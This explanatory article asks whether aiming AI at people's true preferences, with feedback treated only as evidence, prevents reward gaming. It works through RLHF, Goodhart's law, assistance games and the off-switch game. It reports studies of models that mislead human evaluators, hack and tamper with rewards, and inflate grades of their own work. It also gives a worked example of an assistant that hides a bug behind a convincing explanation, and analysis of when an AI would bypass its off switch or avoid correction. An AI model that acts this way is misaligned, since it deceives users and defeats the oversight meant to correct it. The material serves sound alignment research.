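# Does aiming AI at what people actually want, instead of at their feedback, prevent reward gaming?

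## What human feedback measures and what it leaves out

Developers train chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems partly on people's reactions, such as ratings, choices between two answers, corrections and clicks. This feedback signal serves as a sign of the underlying state, meaning what the person wants, thinks on reflection or feels. An AI may learn to earn a good signal without giving people what they want, a failure researchers call reward gaming or reward hacking. One proposed remedy is a fidelity target, which makes the underlying state itself the AI's objective and treats ratings only as evidence of it. Whether this helps depends on how training uses feedback.

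### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program, called the agent. The agent observes a situation and acts, and a reward function turns the result into a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected total reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody can write such a function for "explain this contract to me", so developers train one on people's judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

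*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline for language models. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good example answers. They then ask annotators to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Next, they train a reward model on these comparisons, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Finally, they train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

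A formula known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model links comparisons to scores. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-unit lead gives 73%, and a two-unit lead gives 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

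Statisticians call $r$ a latent utility, which can mislead because $r$ is whatever best predicts what annotators pick. If annotators favour confident prose, $r$ will reflect confidence as well as accuracy, without fitting the data any worse.

The last training step maximises the expected score minus a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

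Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the penalty for drifting counts. Developers include the penalty because the reward model has flaws that the policy would learn to exploit without it.

Rewards now also come from AI judges and from automatic checks such as unit tests, small programs that test whether code gives the right output. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that this moves the weakness elsewhere without removing it. An AI judge also misses some flaws, and a check on the final answer doesn't test how the model reached it.

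### True utility, judgement and signal

The word "reward" often refers to three different quantities. The true utility of an outcome is how good it is for the person, which the AI never observes directly. The person's judgement is how good they think the outcome is, given the time and knowledge they have. The recorded signal is what reaches the training process, whether a click, a score or the output of a reward model.

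Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured true utility, human judgement and training reward separately in an experiment on programming problems. They used correctness as a stand-in for true utility, and counted a program as correct if it passed every unit test for its problem (34 on average). Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model in training for passing the two simplest tests. That reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two human evaluators and only 0.49 between actual correctness and the verdicts.

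After training, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, while correctness barely changed. The model had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A crude training signal doesn't explain the result well, because the signal matched human judgement about as well as a second human would have. Most of the error came from humans misjudging whether the programs were correct.

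### What "what people want" can mean

True utility is also ambiguous, because "good for the person" can mean at least three things. It can refer to the preferences a person's choices reveal; to their considered judgement, meaning what they would endorse with good information and time to think; or to their felt experience from moment to moment.

Recent work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, distinguishes between these readings. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that users may prefer flattery to truth and a quick answer to real understanding. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), RLHF cannot distinguish a deep moral commitment from a passing taste, because it treats all feedback alike. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) places considered judgement at the end of a course of events, and evaluates the whole course by whether the person supports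 it with the preferences they hold by then.

What people report during an experience can conflict with what they choose afterward. In an experiment described in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. The long trial therefore included all the discomfort of the short one and more. The students reported their discomfort throughout by turning a dial, and at 60 seconds the two trials were nearly level, at 8.4 and 8.3 on a scale up to 14. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

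The students felt less discomfort during the short trial but tended to choose the long one. Ratings would not have revealed this conflict, because on average the students also rated the long trial as less uncomfortable overall. The researchers' explanation was that people judge a remembered episode largely by its worst and last moments and give little weight to its length. In a second run without the dial, 24 of 37 people again chose the long trial.

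On reflection, people would probably prefer the shorter trial, which matches what they felt at the time, though the evidence for this is thinner. The researchers doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have turned it down for slowly warming water, and they called choosing the longer trial a mistake. One student, after comparing the durations, muttered that "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Nothing the students said suggested that they had accepted extra pain to get a better memory, though someone could still defend the majority's choice because it left them with one. An AI that learned from their choices would put people through the longer trial, and their ratings would support doing so.

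### Goodhart's law

Since true utility can't be measured directly, training optimises a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea to a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin later reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. Attempts to state the law mathematically are recent.

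Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which it happens:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: optimisation leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
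- *Causal*: someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the scores and teaches nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy. In the usual (possibly legendary) story, the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The variants differ in how much harm they do and how well one can prepare for them. Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is the mildest variant. Suppose a score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width centered on zero. A candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, which is still well above average, and anyone who knows the typical size of the error can correct for it in advance. Extremal failures cannot be anticipated this way, because the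 data come from the region where the proxy still worked.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a causal case in RLHF. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favor length, and training against it then yields longer answers of the same quality. The paper set aside adversarial effects on the ground that its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Models have since become capable of this, and the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues covers some that manipulate AI judges and rewrite the tests used to grade them.

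### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Here, reward hacking means gaining proxy reward while the true utility stagnates or falls. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a game-playing agent that never finishes its race because circling on the spot earns more points, and language models that hard-code answers to pass unit tests. In both cases, the AI finds behaviour that the scoring overvalues, without changing the scoring itself.

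Reward tampering means gaining reward by influencing the process that produces it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe two kinds in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, an agent tampers with the reward function or with the human feedback that shapes it. Their hypothetical example is an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update to keep its reward at the maximum. In the second, an agent tampers with the function's inputs. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. Wireheading is the extreme form of reward tampering, in which the agent takes over its own reward signal. The name recalls experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through electrodes,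 and forgot to eat and sleep.

Both kinds of behaviour appear in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which tests language models in small text-based grid worlds. Each world has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which tracks what the designer intended. In one world, GPT-5-mini hacked the reward by taking a shortcut through a hazardous area, averaging 28.1 points of observed reward but only 13.4 of hidden reward. In another, the task is to water tomatoes, and one square makes every tomato look watered. The model scored 13.3 observed points and 3.4 hidden points there, which is consistent with tampering with the input. However, the prompts did not describe the task, so some of each gap may have arisen because the model had not worked out what it was supposed to do.

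The two problems need different remedies. A more accurate reward function would stop the short cut, but even a perfectly accurate one fails if the agent overwrites it. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no reason to tamper with its reward can still pursue a badly specified one.

### A coding assistant with two options

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program. The assistant can fix the bug, which takes a plain, slightly tedious change to the code, or it can leave the bug in place, hide the symptom and attach a convincing explanation of why the program now works. The numbers below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 1.

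| Action | True value to the user | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hide the bug behind a convincing explanation | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Hiding the bug has a higher expected rating than fixing it (0.9 versus 0.7) but a lower true value (0.3 versus 0.8). An assistant that maximises expected rating therefore hides the bug, while one that maximises true value fixes it. This conflict would remain even if the reward model predicted the user's ratings perfectly, because the model would still score hiding the bug higher.

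The penalty for drifting from the starting policy reduces the shift toward hiding the bug but doesn't reverse it. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each action's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the action's rating and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. If the assistant fixes the bug 90% of the time before RLHF and hides it otherwise, then with $\tau = 0.1$ it hides the bug 45% of the time after RLHF. With half the penalty, $\tau = 0.05$, it hides the bug 86% of the time. The average rating is then 0.87, up from 0.72 before RLHF, and the average true value is 0.37, down from 0.75.

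Hiding the bug is clearly reward hacking. It also borders on tampering, because the explanation leaves the user's standards unchanged but corrupts the information the user judges by those standards, much as the GPS bug corrupts the car's information.

Under a fidelity target, the assistant would choose by the first column of the table, but training records only the second. An assistant that aims at true value but treats ratings as accurate estimates of it will still hide the bug. To choose the fix, it needs some reason, from a source other than the ratings, to think that a convincing explanation inflates them. The correction can be rough, because lowering the hidden bug's estimate by more than 0.2 relative to the fix is enough to change the choice.

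Advocates of value learning, in which the AI treats feedback as evidence of an unknown utility function, think that making the 0.8 the target can remove the incentive to hide the bug, even when the AI observes only ratings. Critics answer that evidence helps only if the AI cannot influence it. Others would change the AI's target, either to how the user actually feels or to the action that an overseer would approve of now. Some deny that the user has any single true preference that a figure like 0.8 could come from.

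## The view that feedback should be treated as evidence of what a person wants

The case for aiming AI at what people want, instead of at their feedback, starts from a difference between two ways of planning. An agent that chooses the plan it predicts will bring the most reward gains by seizing the device that issues the reward. An agent that scores plans with its current utility function gains nothing by seizing the device, unless that function happens to value doing so. Value learning uses the second method but makes the agent uncertain about the utility function, so that feedback can still change what the agent does.

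### Scoring plans instead of predicting rewards

In 2011, Ring and Orseau described a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its sensor readings with any others it chooses. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would use it, since its reward is one of its observations. To avoid this, Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world and using observations only to keep that model accurate.

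In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch keeps its position for four time steps and then resets at random. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the next position. If it watches the switch, it can predict three steps out of four and must guess the other, so it is right 87.5% of the time. It can also turn on a delusion box that makes the switch appear in any position. The agent leaves the box off because points depend on the switch's actual position, and it would lose track of that with the box on and be right only 50% of the time. If points depended on the apparent position, the agent could use the box to match the display to its guesses and never miss.

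Hibbard showed this by example but did not prove it for agents in general. The designer's description of the goal must also match something in the model the agent learns. The choice of utility function still matters, because some functions defined on states of the world favour self-delusion, as *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value*, also from 2011, named the second kind of planner the observation-utility agent. *Embedded Agency* explains the design using the example of a box that issues rewards. An agent told to get high output from the box will try to hack it. If the agent instead uses the current box to score the predicted outcome of each plan, the plan to hack the box gets a low score. This design solves what Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls the "easy problem of wireheading". It removes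 the motive to tamper, whereas punishing an agent for tampering works only for the methods that someone thought of in advance.

Demski and Garrabrant compare the underlying mistake to confusing the use of a word with its mention. "Rome is old" uses a word to talk about a city, while "'Rome' has four letters" is about the word. The reward-predicting agent maximises whatever the function in the box will output, so it can succeed by altering the function. The observation-utility agent instead uses the function to judge the world.

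Everitt and colleagues call the same idea current-reward-function optimisation, and trace it to work by Schmidhuber in 2007. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that time. At time $k$, the two kinds of agent maximise

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-reward: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The first agent can raise its total by changing future settings, while the second judges every future state by the settings in place when it decides.

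An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function can do badly when that function is wrong, as Everitt and colleagues show with a grid world of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects it, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. An optimal standard agent changes the reward function so that both objects are rewarded, and collects everything. A current-reward agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though its later choices will follow its present reward function, it doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. An agent that treats the reward function as unknown, and the user as a trustworthy source of information about it, goes to the user as soon as it can.

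### Agents that are unsure of their own utility function

Dewey's value learners have this kind of uncertainty. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, such an agent assigns a probability to each utility function it might have, and updates these probabilities from its history of observations and actions. In symbols, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

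where $h$ is a possible future history, $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to it, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent would then assign to the utility function $U$. Praise may be part of $h$, but unless some $U$ values praise for its own sake, it counts only through what it reveals about $U$. Take a drone that is delivering a sandwich and doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. A message reading "home" changes its destination because a sandwich delivered there is now probably worth more, and the message itself is worth nothing to the drone.

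The weak spot is $P(U \mid h)$, because the agent helps produce the history it learns from. It might act so that the history favors utility functions that are easy to satisfy. This is part of what Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading.

Dewey's formula also leaves open how a person's behaviour bears on $U$. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) supplied this link by making the person a second player in what researchers now usually call an assistance game. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, later condensed the approach into three principles, according to Quanta Magazine: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

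The formal game is a tuple $\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$ with these parts:

- $S$ is the set of states of the world.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the AI (the R stands for "robot").
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ gives the probability of each next state after both have acted.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of a parameter $\theta$, which encodes what the person wants. Only the human observes $\theta$.
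- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, and both players receive the same one.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the starting distribution, which both players know.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Both players want the expected discounted sum of $R$ to be as high as possible. The AI starts with a belief $b(\theta)$ and revises it after each human action by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

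The policy $\pi^H$ describes how a person with preferences $\theta$ would act, and if that description is wrong, the AI will misread those preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies for the person and the AI depends only on the current state and the AI's belief about $\theta$.

In their example, a human and an AI make office supplies. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the AI makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the AI starts out considering every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human simply makes whatever is worth most at that moment, the AI can infer from two staples that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its best estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

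But if $\theta$ is 0.49, those 90 staples are worth 45.9, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human does better by making one of each. This lowers the immediate reward by 0.02 but leads the AI to the better choice, which gains 4.1. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Teaching and learning both follow from the shared reward, without a separate reward for either.

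The shared reward also removes the motive to game feedback. For the coding assistant, hiding the bug is then worth only its true value of 0.3, however highly the user rates it. Everitt and colleagues found that, under certain assumptions, the only reason agents of this type have to influence a person's feedback is to make it more informative. They could do this by asking a good question or by forcefully interrogating the user.

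### A written reward as a clue to what its author meant

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function that an engineer writes by hand as evidence about $\theta$, just as ratings and demonstrations can be. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works well on such terrain. Later the robot meets lava, which she never considered, and if it takes her function literally, it may drive straight into it.

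Their remedy is to ask which true objectives would have led Alice to write what she wrote, given the terrain she had in mind. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights she meant, $\tilde{M}$ the training terrain, and $\phi(\xi)$ a list of the features of a route $\xi$, such as how much grass it crosses. Then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\, w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\,]\big)$$

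The expectation is how well the robot would do, by Alice's true objective, if it followed her written function on the training terrain. She is more likely to write functions that do well there, and $\beta$ sets how strong this tendency is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each $w^*$, given the function she wrote. Because the training terrain had no lava, a true objective that penalises lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore remains unsure whether lava is bad, so a cautious planner drives around it. In grid-world tests, this method substantially outperformed taking the written function literally.

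### The off-switch game

Uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward acts exactly as if the average of its guesses were true. The lava robot avoided the lava only because its designers had made it averse to risk. An off switch can make an agent careful without added risk aversion, because a person's decision to press it gives the agent information about its reward.

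In the game, an AI is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| The AI's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Expected value |
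|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the person decide is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, because the person permits the good action and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result: with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The advantage over the next best choice is

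$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

where $U$ is the value of the action. Here that is the smaller of 6 and 8. The result depends on the person's choice tracking $U$. If the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

### When the AI stops being unsure

The best-known objection to this result is the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns, and once it has nothing left to learn from the person, deferring has no value to it. This follows from the formula, where $\Delta$ shrinks to zero as the AI's uncertainty does.

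When the AI has little to gain from deferring, human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. If the person makes the wrong call at some fixed rate, then with the beliefs in the table, deferring stays the best choice until that rate reaches about 43%. But if the AI has learned enough to be 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9, so an error rate of 2% is enough to make the AI bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at full certainty, deferring is optimal only if the person never errs.

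One reply is that an AI that really knows better should sometimes overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their second reply is that an AI can know what someone wants without knowing whether a plan will achieve it. The person may know a fact the AI has missed, so their veto still gives the AI information. This second reply is good for present systems, but it weakens as an AI comes to know more than the people overseeing it.

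A third reply is to make the uncertainty last. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that estimates a person's utilities from a signal they send. When the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities. The paper therefore warns against machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty, but leaves open whether designers can build in starting beliefs that favour deference.

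None of these replies covers an AI that is confident and wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a mistaken model of how people give feedback may judge a real correction uninformative and ignore it. An off switch is most useful in that situation, but we can't rely on the AI's uncertainty to protect the switch. The objection therefore shows that uncertainty doesn't guarantee human control. It is weaker against the fidelity target itself, since an AI with an accurate belief about $\theta$ has no reason to game ratings, however certain it is.

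### Assistants trained this way

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in simple environments with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied an assistance game in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human player can see the blueprint of a house, but the AI assistant cannot. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns the pair one point, and each incorrect one loses them one.

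An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own moves helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from building. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves during training. With the same simulated human, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and the AssistanceZero assistant built 27%.

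To simulate the human more realistically, the researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people, trained a model to imitate them, and combined it with planning so that it built at a human pace. They compared their assistant with two others that resemble common products. One predicts the human's next moves, much as code autocomplete does. The other starts from that model and learns to imitate an expert human helper, as in the fine-tuning stage before RLHF.

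| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete-style | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitating an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players gave AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

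These are good results for inferring a goal and helping with it. They provide little evidence about reward gaming, because the simulator calculated the training reward from the blueprint itself. Training therefore used the true utility, which chatbot developers don't have. The researchers also didn't compare their assistant with a full RLHF baseline. RLHF normally compares single responses, and it is hard to say whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up.

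Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Fooling the simulated user would earn no reward, because the judge works from the task description. For a coding assistant, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees, so training would reward the assistant for fixing bugs the user would miss. The judge's verdict is still a proxy, so this would weaken the incentive to deceive but not remove it.

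*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact over $T$ rounds, where the assistant sees only the human's actions. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. The pair's total reward is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would earn, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ and so becomes negligible per round as $T$ increases. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, so even an assistant with exactly the right target may provide much less than ideal help in the hardest cases.

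*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a small block-building game to show how much the AI's inferences depend on its model of the person. The human has one of two shapes in mind and can place a block to the side or on top. What the AI can infer from a placement depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done with the other shape in mind. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language-model agents that must decide when to ask a question. The user's intent is a description in ordinary language, the moves include messages, and the reward depends on the final state. Asking a question is valuable because the answer can change what the agent does next, which is also why deferring was worth 6 in the off-switch game. The designer must fix a model of how users with different intents talk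 before solving the game, and the resulting agent is optimal only for users who fit that model.

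## The view that evidence helps only if the AI cannot shape it

The assistants described so far learn what a person wants from evidence that the assistants' own actions help to produce. An AI that aims to satisfy the person can find out what they want and provide it, or it can steer them towards wants that are easier to satisfy. Demski's hard problem of wireheading is to build an agent that tries to satisfy a human without giving it a reason to make the human easy to satisfy. Observation-utility agents escape the easy problem because they judge their plans with a utility function they already have. A value learner is still learning its utility function, and its actions may affect which one it learns.

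Critics who raise this problem mostly agree that AI should aim at what people actually want. They argue that an agent that has to learn this target regains the incentive to tamper unless something prevents it from controlling the learning. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the simplest proof, for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

### Why a simple value learner still tampers

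In value reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but uses it as evidence about the person's utility function. The person looks at the state $s$ that results from the agent's action and issues a reward equal to its true utility. The agent sees a reward $r$, which may differ from the one the person issued if the agent has tampered with its sensor. It has two sets of beliefs:

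- $B$ covers the world and the sensor. $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of then seeing reward $r$.
- $C$ covers utility functions. $C(u)$ is the probability, before any reward arrives, that $u$ is the person's true utility function. $C(r \mid s)$ is the combined probability of all the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$.

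After seeing $r$, the agent discards every utility function that would have given $s$ a different value and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The value of an action is

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

The reward appears here only as evidence, as value learning intends. But every utility function that survives the update satisfies $u(s) = r$, so the last sum always equals $r$. The formula therefore reduces to

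$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r$$

which is the expected reward. This value learner ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, and it tampers whenever the reward maximiser would.

Suppose the agent can leave its sensor alone or make it permanently show a reward of 1. One utility function, $u_1$, gives the state with an untouched sensor a value of 1 and the state with a tampered sensor a value of 0. Another, $u_2$, reverses these values. The agent starts out 80% sure of $u_1$ and 20% sure of $u_2$.

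| Action | Reward the agent expects to see | What it would conclude | $V(a)$ | Value by its initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sensor alone | 1 (80%) or 0 (20%) | $u_1$ after a 1, $u_2$ after a 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tamper | 1 (100%) | $u_2$ | 1 | 0.2 |

The agent tampers, although it began 80% sure that tampering was worthless. According to $B$, the tampered sensor shows 1 whatever the person thinks, but the rule for updating $C$ still treats that 1 as the person's verdict. Designers could fix the rule by specifying how each possible state distorts the reward, but this is probably too hard in most settings because they would have to recognise a tampered sensor within the agent's representation of the world.

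Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give conditions under which a reward maximiser always tampers: it can always tamper and thereby see the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most a lower average $r_{\text{task}}$. Tampering is then better by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however heavily the agent discounts the future. They also trained two language models, of seven and eight billion parameters, to do a task and then grade their own answers.

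When Llama-3.1-8B's grade for its own summaries served as its reward, it gave them about 0.95, though they scored only about 0.05 for overlap with a reference summary. A copy trained on the overlap score reached about 0.20 on that measure. Models that graded themselves overrated their summaries by 0.92 when the grade affected the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. Control over the reward therefore explains a good part of the inflation, and overconfidence explains the rest. The models were small, and giving oneself a high grade is about the easiest form of tampering.

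### A condition that removes the incentive

The proposed remedy restricts the agent to consistent actions. An action is consistent if, for every state $s$ it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Each reward must be as likely as if it came directly from the person's true utility function. In the example, leaving the sensor alone passes the test because $B$ and $C$ both assign a probability of 0.8 to a reward of 1. Tampering fails because $B$ assigns that reward a probability of 1, while $C$ assigns it 0.2. The test doesn't require a list of forbidden tricks or a way to tell from the agent's internal state whether its sensor is intact.

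The proof that this removes the incentive takes two steps. Before a consistent action, the probability that the agent expects to assign to any utility function afterwards is

$$\sum_r C(u \mid s,r)\, B(r \mid s) = \sum_r C(u \mid s,r)\, C(r \mid s) = C(u)$$

The first equality uses the consistency condition. The second follows from Bayes' rule: if rewards arrive as often as $C$ predicts, the possible updates average out to the belief the agent started with. Putting the result into the original formula gives

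$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The agent's objective no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing what its sensor shows. It can still learn from what it observes. For example, deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

The theorem holds only if $B$ and $C$ agree in every state where the sensor works and at least one action passes the test. Under these conditions the agent has no motive of its own to tamper with the sensor, but accidents or other people could still corrupt it. The candidate utility functions must not include one that assigns value to a high reading for its own sake, because such a function fits any reward the agent could see. The proof covers only one action and one reward.

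The main unsolved problem is how to obtain $C$. One proposal is to calculate it from $B$, using a few states in which the designers know the sensor works. In a toy model with ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. The ordinary agent always made its sensor show the highest reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only among states with a working sensor. For a goal as complex as a person's preferences, it is still unclear which utility functions to include and how closely $B$ and $C$ must agree.

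Designers could skip the test and have the agent maximise its current average over $C$. The agent would then have no reason to tamper with rewards, but it would have a reason to stop learning, because learning would change the average its later self pursues. Everitt and Hutter (2018) caution in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that neural networks don't update their beliefs perfectly, so proofs about ideal Bayesian agents apply to them only loosely.

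### Learning that the agent cannot rig

The middle step of the proof, that the expected later belief equals the present one, is a version of a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). A Bayesian reasoner cannot expect new evidence to move its beliefs in a predictable direction, since it would already have moved them. Armstrong requires the same of beliefs about values and calls this requirement conservation of expected ethics. Under it, no action may change the probability the agent expects to assign later to any utility function.

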